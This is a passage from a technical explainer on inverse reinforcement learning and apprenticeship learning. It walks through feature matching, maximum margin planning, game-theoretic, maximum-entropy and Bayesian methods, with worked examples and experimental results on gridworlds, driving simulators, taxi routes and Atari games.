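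When the algorithm ends, at least one policy on the list earns within ε of the demonstrator's return or better, but which one depends on the unknown weights. The engineer can try the policies and choose one. Alternatively, the algorithm can mix them, so that the robot picks one policy at random at the start of each run, with fixed probabilities, and follows it throughout. The mixture's feature expectations are the average of its policies' feature expectations, weighted by those probabilities, so the right probabilities bring them within ε of the demonstrator's.

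The two rooms from the previous section give an example of such a mixture. The demonstrator starts in the left room, presses "go" there one time in six, and stays in the right room once it arrives. Its discounted totals are 4 for the left room and 6 for the right, or (4, 6). The algorithm starts with a policy that never leaves the left room, which has totals of (10, 0). The weights that give the demonstrator the largest advantage over this policy are about −0.71 for left and 0.71 for right. The best policy for those weights goes right at once and has totals of (1, 9). No weights now score the demonstrator above both policies, so the algorithm stops. Using the first policy in one run out of three and the second in the other two gives average totals of exactly (4, 6), the same as the demonstrator's.

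This robot earns the same reward as the demonstrator under any weights for the two rooms, but in a third of its runs it stays on the left forever, which the demonstrator never does. The weights it used along the way are also wrong, because only equal weights make the demonstrator's policy optimal. Under a strong preference for the right room, the demonstrator's delay would be a mistake.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to make a mixture look less odd by converting it into a single policy that randomises at each step and has the same feature expectations. In each state, the new policy takes each action in the same proportion as the mixture does, with later visits discounted. In the two-room example, the new policy presses "go" on the left one time in six, exactly as the demonstrator does. The features in that example record every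 state, but with fewer features than states, the converted policy can still differ from the demonstrator's.

### How many rounds and recordings?

Abbeel and Ng prove that the algorithm stops after a number of rounds that grows at most in proportion to

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) ).

For the demonstrations, they show that m recordings are enough to come within ε of the demonstrator's return with probability 1 − δ, if

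m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ).

Both bounds depend on the number of features, not the number of states, which can be much larger. The bounds are still conservative. With ten features, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.5 and a 5% risk of failure, the second formula gives about 48,000 recordings, whereas the driving experiment below used one.

Abbeel and Ng also offer a simpler version, the projection method. It keeps a running mixture of policies and sets the weights to the difference between the demonstrator's feature expectations and the mixture's. It then computes the best policy for those weights and shifts the mixture towards that policy by the amount that brings it closest to the demonstrator. Zahavy and colleagues recognised this as a case of the Frank–Wolfe method, a general technique for convex problems from 1956. They added steps that take probability away from unhelpful policies chosen in earlier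 rounds. With these steps, the number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error. Halving ε therefore adds a fixed number of rounds, whereas it roughly quadruples the original bound.

Recordings are usually harder to get than computing time. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) report that earlier error bounds for IRL shrink with the square root of the number of recordings, so halving the bound takes four times as many. They prove a bound that halves when the number of recordings doubles, for linear rewards and a soft-optimal model of behaviour, in which better actions are more likely but not certain. The error here is the distance between the robot's distribution of trajectories and the demonstrator's, beyond the smallest gap the features allow, so it isn't directly comparable to a gap in return.

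### Gridworld and five ways to drive

Abbeel and Ng first tested the method on grids of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 blocks with one feature per block. Each block had a one-in-ten chance of carrying a reward. The agent had the same moves, with the same randomness, as in Ng and Russell's five-by-five grid. In 40 runs with the demonstrator's feature expectations known exactly, the projection version of the algorithm converged slightly faster than the other version.

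The experimenters then varied the number of recordings and compared the method with three forms of copying. One repeated the expert's action in any square the expert had visited and moved at random elsewhere. The other two learned a single rule for each block, either the expert's most frequent action there or an action chosen at random with the expert's frequencies. The reward-based method approached the expert's performance with far fewer recordings than any of the three. The block-by-block rules could never reach the expert's level, because the best direction can change within a block. However, the reward-based method had the advantage of being given the dynamics and features that matched the blocks used to define the reward.

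The second test was a motorway simulator. The car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than the rest of the traffic, and could steer into any of three lanes or onto the grass on either side. Fifteen features described which lane or strip of grass the car was on and its distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of the experimenters demonstrated five styles of driving for two minutes each, including some that would be undesirable on a real road. After 30 rounds, the experimenters picked a policy for each style by inspection.

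| Style | Collisions: driver | Collisions: robot | Right lane: driver | Right lane: robot | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid other cars, prefer the right | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.598 | 0.604 | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.470 | 0.576 | 0.234 |
| Right lane, swerve off-road to avoid cars | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.706 | 0.745 | −0.106 |
| Off-road, return to hit cars in the right lane | 0.060 | 0.057 | 0.291 | 0.267 | 0.108 |
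| Middle lane, ignore other cars | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.009 |

Abbeel and Ng judged that the robot reproduced every driving style, and the collision figures support this. The match was looser on other measures. For example, the robot that tried to hit cars spent noticeably more time in the right lane than its teacher. The policies could not be scored against a true reward because the driver had only demonstrated each style, without specifying a reward.

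Neu and Szepesvári tested the margin version on smaller grids, ten squares by ten, with five features and ten recordings of 100 steps. They measured how far the learned action probabilities were from the expert's. The average error was 0.047 with the original features, 0.070 after they mixed the features linearly, and 0.247 after they added random noise. Their own method, which adjusts the reward until the resulting policy agrees with the expert's actions, had errors of 0.005, 0 and 0.016 in the same three cases. The comparison favours their method because it was designed to reduce exactly this error, whereas Abbeel and Ng promise only a similar return, not similar actions. The test still shows how much the result can depend on the engineer's choice of features.

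### What Abbeel and Ng gave up

Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward. The weights for the five driving styles mostly look sensible, with collisions weighted negatively for the careful drivers and positively for the aggressive ones, but no theorem supports them. For the driver who never left the middle lane, the weights were 0.81 for that lane, −0.28 for the left lane, −0.51 for the right lane and between −0.01 and −0.02 for the grass. With these weights, a robot that found the middle lane closed would drive on the grass rather than in another lane. Nothing in the demonstration supports that choice. As in the attic problem, the demonstration left a gap, which the algorithm filled with whatever weights separated the driver from the policies it had tried.

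Not finding the true reward hardly matters to an engineer who will use the robot on the same motorway as in the demonstrations. The guarantee holds for the mixture of policies under the original dynamics. If the features don't quite capture the reward, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest error in any state.

Many policies can have the same feature expectations, as *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, so matching them does not fully determine even the robot's behaviour. Maximum entropy methods use a rule from probability theory to choose among these policies. Maximum margin planning looks for a single reward under which the demonstrated behaviour scores clearly higher than the alternatives, rather than trying to match feature expectations. A game-theoretic method looks for the policy that does best relative to the demonstrator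 under the least favourable reward weights.

### Maximum margin planning

Many mobile robots navigate with a cost map, which assigns a cost to each patch of ground, and a planner, which finds the route with the lowest total cost. Engineers usually tune the costs by hand. *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) presents a way to learn them from example routes, which may come from several maps with different starting points and goals. The result has to work on maps the demonstrator never saw, so a list of policies for one environment would not help.

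They define a loss for every alternative route, for instance the number of cells it visits that the teacher's route does not. The method then looks for small weights w such that, for every alternative,

w · f(teacher's route) + slack ≥ w · f(alternative) + loss(alternative),

where f adds up the features along a route. A route that differs from the teacher's in two cells must score at least 2 points lower, and one that differs in twenty cells at least 20 points lower. The slack allows violations at a price, because a teacher's route may not be the best one under any weights. The method minimises half the squared length of w plus the price of the slack. This problem is convex and has exactly one solution, so the ambiguity disappears, but only because the engineer has chosen a loss and a price. A different loss would generally give different weights.

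There are too many possible routes to check one by one. The algorithm therefore uses the robot's own planner to find the worst offender:

1. Make each cell more attractive than its current weights imply, by the amount of its loss, and compute the best route.
2. Compare the features of that route with those of the teacher's.
3. Raise the reward for features that the teacher's route has more of, lower it for features that the planned route has more of, and shrink all the weights slightly.
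4. Repeat with the new weights.

If the teacher's route crosses ten cells of road and the planned route crosses two of road and five of grass, the reward for road rises by 8 times the step size and the reward for grass falls by 5 times the step size. The adjustment in step 1 makes training harder than the real task by giving the planner a bonus for leaving the teacher's route. Weights that keep the planner on that route despite the bonus should do so comfortably without it. A fixed step size quickly brings the weights close to the solution, while shrinking steps take longer but reach it.

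In one experiment, a single route drawn on a satellite image was enough to train a planner to follow roads in another part of the image. A different route, which left the road for the cover of trees, trained it to stay hidden. In another experiment, the planner used laser measurements from a helicopter and learned to keep to roads and avoid buildings and grass. For comparison, the researchers tried behavioural cloning from local features, which predicted the teacher's next move correctly 70 to 85% of the time but produced poor routes, as one would expect when errors compound. They also learned costs from terrain that a trainer had labelled as low, medium or high cost. The resulting routes were clearly worse than the margin method's, even though the trainer had already seen the maps that method produced.

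These tests were narrow, and much of the evidence consists of pictures of routes. Later versions were used for more varied tasks, including foot placement and grasping, according to Ratliff, Bagnell and colleagues in *Maximum Margin Planning (MMP)*. Engineers also applied margin methods to off-road vehicles.

Ratliff and colleagues see their approach as less demanding than matching feature expectations, which makes the robot perform nearly as well as the demonstrator under every possible set of weights. They aim only to reproduce the demonstrator's routes and take no position on whether the demonstrator is pursuing a reward. The learned costs are therefore a tool for planning, and a cost of 5 for grass is not evidence that the demonstrator dislikes grass.

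### Doing better than the demonstrator

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, noticed that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee keeps the robot's return within ε of the expert's in both directions, so the robot can't do much better than the expert either. If the engineer knows whether each feature is good or bad, though not how much it matters, the robot can sometimes outperform the expert.

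They treat the problem as a game between two players. One chooses the robot's policy, and the other chooses the weights that make that policy look worst compared with the demonstrator. Features are defined so that more is always better, and the weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The robot's best guaranteed advantage is

v* = max over policies ψ of min over weights w of [ w · μ(ψ) − w · μ(demonstrator) ].

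This number is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it is the same if the weights are chosen first, and the best policy for any fixed weights does at least as well as the demonstrator.

Suppose the features are speed and safety, and a mediocre driver's totals are (5, 5). A reckless policy has totals of (9, 4) and a cautious one has (4, 9). Each scores 1 less than the driver if only its weaker feature matters. A robot that picks one of the two policies at random before each run, with equal probability, averages (6.5, 6.5) and so scores 1.5 more than the driver on average for every permitted set of weights. However, in the half of its runs that use the reckless policy, the robot is less safe than the driver.

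Syed and Schapire find such a mixture by adjusting the weights in small steps. Their algorithm starts with equal weights and computes the best policy for them. It then reduces every weight, with larger reductions for features on which the policy is further ahead of the demonstrator, so features on which the robot lags gain relative importance. In the example, the first round produces the reckless policy and shifts weight towards safety, which makes the cautious policy best in the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, the robot gets a mixture in which each round's policy is equally likely.

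With k features, the bound on the number of rounds grows with log k for the new algorithm, compared with k log k for the earlier one. Going from 10 features to 1,000 triples the new bound and multiplies the old one by about 300. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (2016) treats the two methods as versions of one problem that differ in which weights they allow. Abbeel and Ng allow positive and negative weights, so a robot whose feature totals differ from the demonstrator's in any direction will score worse than the demonstrator under some of those weights.

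Syed and Schapire compared their algorithm with the projection method in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove fast and did not care about collisions, and another drove slowly while trying to hit cars and leave the road.

| Demonstrator and method | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
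| Fast driver | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection, from fast driver | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Game, from fast driver | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad driver | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection, from bad driver | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game, from bad driver | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Game, no demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The robot that learned from the fast driver still had a collision every two seconds. It could not slow down without scoring lower than the driver under weights that reward only speed. With the bad driver, the results were the same as with no demonstrator, so on these measures the robot's good driving came from the engineer's knowledge that collisions are bad and speed is good. *Maximum Margin Planning* also lets engineers add such knowledge, for example by requiring one kind of terrain to have at least twice the cost of another.

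*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the same game. In its example of learning to drive from motorway footage, the expert and a behavioural clone both earn 90% as much as the game-playing robot. An engineer who is unsure whether a feature is good or bad can include both the feature and its negative. Syed and Schapire show that if this is done for every feature, v* falls to zero and the robot goes back to mimicking the demonstrator. The fixed signs also determine in advance how a driver who hits other cars is interpreted. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm gave collisions a positive weight when the driver sought them out, whereas in the game the same driving counts as incompetence.

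## How do probabilistic methods choose among the rewards that fit?

Different robot behaviours can match the same demonstrator's feature expectations. With Abbeel and Ng's method, for example, the robot in the two rooms stayed on the left forever in a third of its runs. Inconsistent demonstrators are another problem. If a driver takes the ring road on most mornings and the bridge on the rest, only rewards that rate the two routes equally make every trip optimal, and those rewards don't reflect that the driver usually takes the ring road. Probabilistic methods use how often a demonstrator chooses each option as evidence of how strongly they prefer one to another.

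### The least committed distribution

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assign a probability to every path the demonstrator might take. Like Abbeel and Ng, they require the average features under the model to equal the average in the recordings. Among all the distributions that meet this requirement, they choose the one with the highest entropy,

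H = −Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ),

where ζ is a path and the sum runs over all paths. Entropy is zero when one path is certain and highest when all paths are equally likely. The distribution with the highest entropy is the least committed one, because it favours some paths over others only as far as the features require.

A companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), explains the idea with a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by driving in circles on one trip and avoiding interstates and bridges on all the others. That distribution has very low entropy, so the maximum entropy rule instead spreads the miles and bridge crossings over many trips.

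Suppose three routes take 10, 20 and 30 minutes, time is the only feature, and the driver averages 20 minutes. Always taking the middle route gives that average, with an entropy of 0. Choosing between the other two with equal probability also gives it, with an entropy of 0.69. Taking each route a third of the time has an entropy of 1.10, the highest possible, so the maximum-entropy rule selects it. If the driver averages 15 minutes instead, the rule gives the routes probabilities of about 62%, 27% and 12%. Each extra ten minutes multiplies the probability by 0.43. The rule can still be badly wrong when a feature is missing. A driver who always takes the middle route, perhaps because it passes a bakery, also averages 20 minutes, and the model will keep predicting all three routes until the engineer adds a feature for the bakery.

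*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mentions a formal argument for the maximum entropy rule. Suppose an adversary can pick the true distribution from all those that match the features, and the model's penalty grows as it gives less probability to what actually happens. If the penalty is logarithmic, the maximum entropy distribution has the smallest worst-case expected penalty.

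### From entropy to a reward

The constant factor of 0.43 is no accident. To maximise entropy subject to constraints, one gives each constraint a multiplier and looks for the highest point of

−Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ) + w · (Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) − f̃) + c (Σ P(ζ) − 1).

Here f(ζ) adds up the features along a path and f̃ is the average in the recordings. The multipliers w enforce the match in features, and c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero gives −ln P(ζ) − 1 + w · f(ζ) + c = 0, and therefore

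P(ζ) = exp(w · f(ζ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(w · f) over all paths. The derivation never assumed a reward, but w · f(ζ) behaves like one. Paths with equal totals are equally likely, and paths with higher totals are exponentially more likely. The multipliers are the weights of the inferred reward.

The ratio of two paths' probabilities depends only on the difference between their rewards. If a driver takes the ring road on 75 of 100 trips and the bridge on 25, the ratio is 3, so the ring road's reward must be higher by ln 3, or about 1.10. If the ring road is five minutes faster and time is the only feature, each extra minute lowers the reward by 0.22. With the same weight, the model predicts that if one of two routes on another trip is ten minutes faster, the driver will take it nine times out of ten.

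To find the weights in larger problems, the algorithm maximises the probability of the recorded paths. The average log probability of a recording is w · f̃ − ln Z, and its gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest, is

f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ),

the demonstrated features minus the features the model predicts. With a weight of zero on the ring road, the model predicts 50 trips in 100. The driver made 75, so the algorithm raises the weight, and it stops at 1.10, where prediction and recordings agree. When actions have certain outcomes the problem is convex, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a poor solution. The resulting distribution is unique, and so are the weights unless some combination of features is the same on every path.

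Computing the predicted features is the hard part, because the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing every path by working backwards from the destination. For each state, the algorithm computes the sum of exp(reward) over all paths from that state to the destination. It can calculate this sum from the sums for the states one step ahead. The probability of an action is the share of its state's sum that comes from paths beginning with that action. A second pass, forwards from the start, gives the expected number of visits to each state.

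Since the features match, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee of equal return applies here too. In an earlier abstract also called *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey claim that this guarantee holds even when the data do not determine the exact reward.

### Twenty-five taxi drivers

The researchers developed the method to model how drivers choose routes, which people often disagree about. For *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, they asked 21 students to choose among marked routes under six conditions, such as the morning rush hour or fresh snow. On the trip the students knew best, no more than eight chose any one of the seven routes under any condition, and only six kept to a single route under all six conditions. Four commercial route planners recommended three different routes for the same trip.

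For the main study, Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They modelled the road network as a Markov decision process with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 moves between them as actions. They split the data into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained the model on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested it on the other 7,403.

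The reward had 22 features: miles driven on each class of road, at each class of speed and on roads with different numbers of lanes, plus the number of turns of each kind. The weights were the same for every destination, so all the drivers' trips contributed to a single reward. To save computing time, the model included only reasonably good routes.

Given the start and end of each test trip, five methods predicted the route.

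| Method | Average share of distance matched | Trips with at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by road speed | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-by-action model, likeliest route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-by-action model, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

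Maximum entropy did best on every measure, and the researchers report that the differences are statistically significant at the 1% level. It beat the fastest route by about six percentage points, but the best rival by only about one. The difference in the last column is larger. If the logarithms are natural, the maximum entropy model gave the drivers' actual routes, on a geometric average, nearly three times the probability that the action-by-action model did.

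The action-by-action model assumes that the driver chooses each turn according to the value of the best route that follows it. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. One leaves A by its own road, while the other two share a first stretch and then split. The action-by-action model gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the others 25% each, because it divides the probability at A between two roads. These figures may change on the return trip, whereas maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third in both directions. However, if the two routes that split differ by only one block, a driver may well think of them as a single route, and the 50% prediction would then be better.

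The model also expresses penalties in seconds, adding 1.4 seconds for each extra road segment to the penalties for turns and miles. These penalties predict the drivers' routes but may not match the drivers' reasons. Traffic was not among the 22 features, so a driver who avoids a wide road because it is jammed every evening would appear to dislike wide roads.

### When actions have uncertain outcomes

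On a road map, the driver's choices alone determine the path, but in many robot tasks chance also affects it. For these tasks, Ziebart and colleagues multiply each path's exp(reward) by the probability of the chance events along it. They offer this as an approximation that assumes chance has only a limited effect on behaviour.

The approximation can greatly overestimate how likely a demonstrator is to take risks. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a gamble gives 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The safe action has a weight of e¹ = 2.72. The gamble has a weight of 0.1 × e⁵ + 0.9 × e⁰ = 15.74, so the model predicts that the demonstrator will gamble with probability 15.74 / 18.46 = 0.85. Yet the gamble's average reward is only 0.5, half that of the safe action. The error arises because the formula weights the lucky outcome as if the demonstrator could choose it, so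 under the model 94% of gambles win instead of 10%.

An observer who uses the path formula will infer the wrong reward from a demonstrator who weighs expected rewards. This demonstrator chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(expected reward), and so gambles with probability e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e¹) = 0.38. From that frequency, the observer will conclude that the prize is worth about 2 to the demonstrator, when it is worth 5.

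A related fault is that maximising the entropy of whole paths favours actions with uncertain results. The *Primer* shows that this entropy is the sum of the randomness in the demonstrator's choices and the randomness in the outcomes of those choices. Even if the prize comes up exactly one time in ten, the gamble gets a bonus of 0.33 for its unpredictability, which raises the probability of choosing it from 0.38 to 0.46.

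Maximum causal entropy IRL, which Ziebart and others introduced in 2010, counts only the randomness in the choices. Causal entropy is the discounted sum over time of the entropy of each action, given the state the demonstrator is in when choosing it. The method looks for the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the demonstrator's feature expectations, while the dynamics stay as they are. The solution has this form:

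π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) )

Q(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) + γ E[ V(s′) ]

V(s) = ln Σ over actions a of exp( Q(s, a) )

The last two lines together are the soft Bellman equation, which replaces the ordinary equation's maximum over actions with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. If one action is far better than the rest, the soft value is almost equal to the maximum. If several actions are about equally good, the soft value is higher than the value of any of them. A demonstrator who follows this policy is soft-optimal, meaning that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value and no action is impossible. When each action has only one possible outcome, the policy gives the same path probabilities as the original method.

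The algorithm again alternates between planning and learning:

1. Start with any weights w.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equation for those weights to get a policy.
3. Compute the policy's feature expectations and subtract them from the demonstrator's.
4. Move the weights a small step in the direction of the difference, and repeat from step 2 until the difference is small.

In the kitchen, going round by the hall is worth 6.2 and crossing the rug is worth 5.3. A soft-optimal robot goes round with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.9) = 0.71 and crosses the rest of the time. When a perfectly rational robot went round every day, an observer could infer only that the reward for a spill was −10 or lower. Because the soft-optimal robot sometimes crosses, an observer who sees it go round on 71% of days can infer that the routes differ in value by 0.9, which puts the reward for a spill at −20.

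The figure depends on how consistent the observer assumes the robot is. With twice the assumed sensitivity to differences in value, the same 71% implies a gap of only 0.45 and a reward of −15 for a spill. If every recording shows a detour, the method has no best estimate, because a harsher penalty always makes the recordings a little more probable. Later sections cover what soft-optimal behaviour can reveal in general and what happens when people choose in some other way.

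### The same model in economics

Economists had been using this choice rule for decades. With a parameter σ for the amount of randomness, it is

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ over actions a′ of exp(Q(s, a′)/σ),

which economists call the multinomial logit model. Daniel McFadden used it in 1973 for one-off choices, and Rust extended it to sequences of decisions in his study of the bus superintendent Harold Zurcher. Economists call models of this kind dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust show that they lead to the same soft Bellman equation as maximum causal entropy.

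The economic derivation uses random shocks instead of entropy. The person's reward for an action is r(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a shock that the person sees and the observer does not. For example, Zurcher might have known that a particular engine was making an odd noise. The person always picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a). If the shocks are independent, average zero and follow a Gumbel distribution with scale σ, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, then the probability of picking each action is exactly the logit formula. The expected value of the best action is σ ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ), the soft value. Choices become perfectly predictable as σ shrinks to zero and uniformly random as it grows.

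Estimation works in much the same way in both fields. The algorithm above adjusts reward weights in the same two loops that Rust used to estimate engine costs. For linear rewards, the *Primer* shows that matching features and maximising the probability of the recorded actions are the same problem. Maximising that probability also works for other kinds of reward, including neural networks.

Economists and IRL researchers interpret the randomness differently. In economic models, it reflects good reasons that the observer can't see. In IRL, Rawat and Rust write, the entropy term amounts to a direct preference for randomising, and they see no clear reason why people should have one. They mention an alternative in which learning about the options takes effort. This leads to the same formula, but so far only for one-off decisions. Many IRL researchers instead treat the randomness as mistakes, as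 the *Primer* does.

The choice of interpretation matters to anyone who wants to help the demonstrator. Suppose a person, rather than a robot, carries the cup and goes round the rug 71% of the time. If the crossings are mistakes, the person's average reward is 5.94, and a helper who blocks the rug raises it to 6.2. If the person crosses only when there is a good reason to, the average including those reasons is 6.54, and blocking the rug lowers it to 6.2. Recordings of the person's choices fit both interpretations equally well.

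Economists need the preferences themselves for forecasts like the one about the Danish car tax, while machine learning researchers mostly want a machine that acts well. Google Maps, for instance, learned route preferences from 110 million trips to recommend better routes. Reinforcement learning also uses the soft Bellman equation when there is no demonstrator, because a policy that never rules out an action keeps exploring.

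### A probability for every reward

Maximum entropy methods give a distribution over behaviour but only one reward, whereas Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007, gives a distribution over rewards. It starts with a prior, the probability of each reward before any observation. The likelihood is the probability of the recorded actions under each reward. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives the posterior, the probability of each reward given the recorded actions.

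The usual likelihood again assumes a soft-optimal demonstrator:

P(recordings | R) = Π over recorded pairs (s, a) of exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ over actions a′ of exp(βQ*(s, a′))

The coefficient β measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action, and corresponds to 1/σ in the economic model. Q* is the ordinary optimal value, so it is calculated as if all later choices will be perfect, even though the demonstrator may make a mistake in the current one. This is the action-by-action model from the taxi study.

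In the earlier coffee example, with β = 1, an observer might consider three possible rewards for a spill, −5, −20 and −50, and think them equally likely at first. The robot goes round with probability 0.39, 0.71 and 0.97 under these rewards, respectively.

| Reward for a spill | Prior | After five detours | After five detours and one crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 33% | 1% | 7% |
| −20 | 33% | 17% | 65% |
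| −50 | 33% | 82% | 29% |

The single crossing changes the picture because a robot that dreads spills would hardly ever do it.

Suppose somebody now fits the thinner rug, which causes a spill one time in twenty. An engineer who keeps only the most probable reward for a spill, −20, calculates that crossing is worth 6.65 and going round 6.2, and lets the robot cross. Averaged over the posterior, the reward for a spill is about −28 and crossing is worth 6.31, so its advantage over going round is much smaller. There is also a 29% chance that crossing is worth only 5.3. A cautious engineer who knew this would send the robot round by the hall or ask for more demonstrations, but an engineer with only the single estimate would see no reason to do either.

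The posterior doesn't remove the ambiguity of IRL. Potential shaping changes Q* by the same amount for every action in a state, so a reward and its shaped versions always have the same likelihood. Their relative probabilities therefore stay the same as in the prior, however many recordings the observer collects. An advantage of the Bayesian approach is that this remaining uncertainty is visible in the posterior, which it wouldn't be if the method returned only one reward.

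### Getting a posterior for larger problems

With three candidate rewards, the posterior probabilities can be worked out on a calculator. When every state has its own reward, there are too many candidates to list, so Ramachandran and Amir sampled them with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each candidate in proportion to its posterior probability. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this walk must repeatedly solve the decision problem and scales poorly as the number of unknowns grows.

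Their method, QVIRL, speeds up the calculation in two ways. First, it works with the optimal values Q* and derives the reward from them through the Bellman equation:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ E[ max over actions a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

QVIRL infers Q-values first and then computes rewards from them in one step, because computing Q-values from rewards would require solving the whole planning problem. ValueWalk, an earlier method, also worked this way but relied on sampling. QVIRL instead uses variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution as closely as possible to the posterior. A neural network gives a mean and a spread for each Q-value and estimates how the Q-values vary together.

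Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL on 100 random eight-by-eight grids, with five demonstrations of five steps on each. They used ValueWalk, a slow method that samples from the true posterior, as the reference. They also tested AVRIL, a variational method from 2021 that keeps only a single estimate of the Q-values. A well-calibrated posterior's 90% intervals should contain the true reward about 90% of the time. Returns in the table are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 100. The cautious policy maximises the average return over the worst tenth of the rewards in the posterior.

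| Method | True reward inside 90% interval | Return of ordinary policy | Return of cautious policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | −22.2 | 36.7 |

AVRIL's intervals were far too narrow, and its ordinary policy did worse than moving at random. QVIRL came close to the slow method on both measures, but its cautious policy was little better than its ordinary one. In the worst tenth of cases, measured with ValueWalk's posterior, they scored 49.7 and 49.0 respectively, a difference well within the margin of error.

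QVIRL also learned to play two Atari games from raw pixels, which its developers say no Bayesian IRL method had done before. With 20 demonstrations, it averaged 19.7 points in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a strong method that gives no posterior, averaged 20.0 and 740. QVIRL therefore played almost as well while also providing a posterior.

In the grids and the Atari games, the demonstrators were programs that followed the choice rule assumed in the likelihood. The good calibration shows that QVIRL approximates the posterior well when demonstrators follow this rule. Human demonstrators may not follow it, so the posterior can be narrow and still be centred on the wrong reward.

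### Choosing which demonstrations to ask for

A posterior shows what the observer is unsure about, so it can help decide which demonstration to request next. The best request depends on whether the aim is to know the reward or to act well, the distinction Ramachandran and Amir drew. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) develop a rule for each aim. For example, once a robot has learned that lava is worse than grass, an engineer doesn't need to find out how much worse, though someone studying the demonstrator's preferences might still want to know.

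Both rules choose the starting state from which a demonstration should yield the most information. One measures information about the reward, while the other, PAC-EIG, measures information about whether the robot's current choice in each state is right, nearly right or wrong. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that, with posterior probability at least 1 − δ, the robot's expected return is less than ε below the best possible.

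Bajgar and colleagues prove an upper limit on the expected number of demonstrations PAC-EIG needs to reach this standard. They describe it as the first such guarantee for imperfect demonstrators. They argue that until the standard is met, a demonstration from some state yields at least a certain amount of information, and the initial uncertainty is finite. The limit is extremely loose. For a grid of 100 squares with four actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε and δ both 0.1, it is about 1.5 trillion demonstrations. In an experiment on a grid of that size with two possible starting squares, a version of the rule that gives more weight to frequently visited states reached the standard within 50 requests, each for a single action.

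Under an earlier rule, the learner requested demonstrations that started where the demonstrator's actions were hardest to predict. The researchers built a grid on which this rule fails completely. One corner is a jail that no agent can leave, so every action there is equally good and a soft-optimal demonstrator picks among them at random. More demonstrations don't make these actions easier to predict, so the learner never stopped requesting demonstrations from the jail. Both new rules led to an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs.

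The advantage was smaller on random eight-by-eight grids where the robot could start anywhere. There, both rules did about as well as a 2018 method that looks for states where the robot risks losing the most. The two rules also did about equally well whether the aim was to learn the reward or to find a good policy.

These experiments relied on sampling, which limited them to small problems. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues later used QVIRL's posterior to choose the demonstrations instead. On small grids, QVIRL did nearly as well as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten requests. In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task with continuous states, using QVIRL's uncertainty to choose the starting points worked substantially better than choosing them at random.

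## What if nobody can list the right features in advance?

Most of the methods described so far build the reward from features that an engineer has chosen. In a home or an office, nobody can be sure they have listed everything that matters. If a feature is missing, the algorithm attributes its effect to whichever listed feature happened to be present. For example, if traffic isn't listed, a taxi driver who avoids a wide, jammed road can appear to dislike wide roads.

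### The bowl and the laptop

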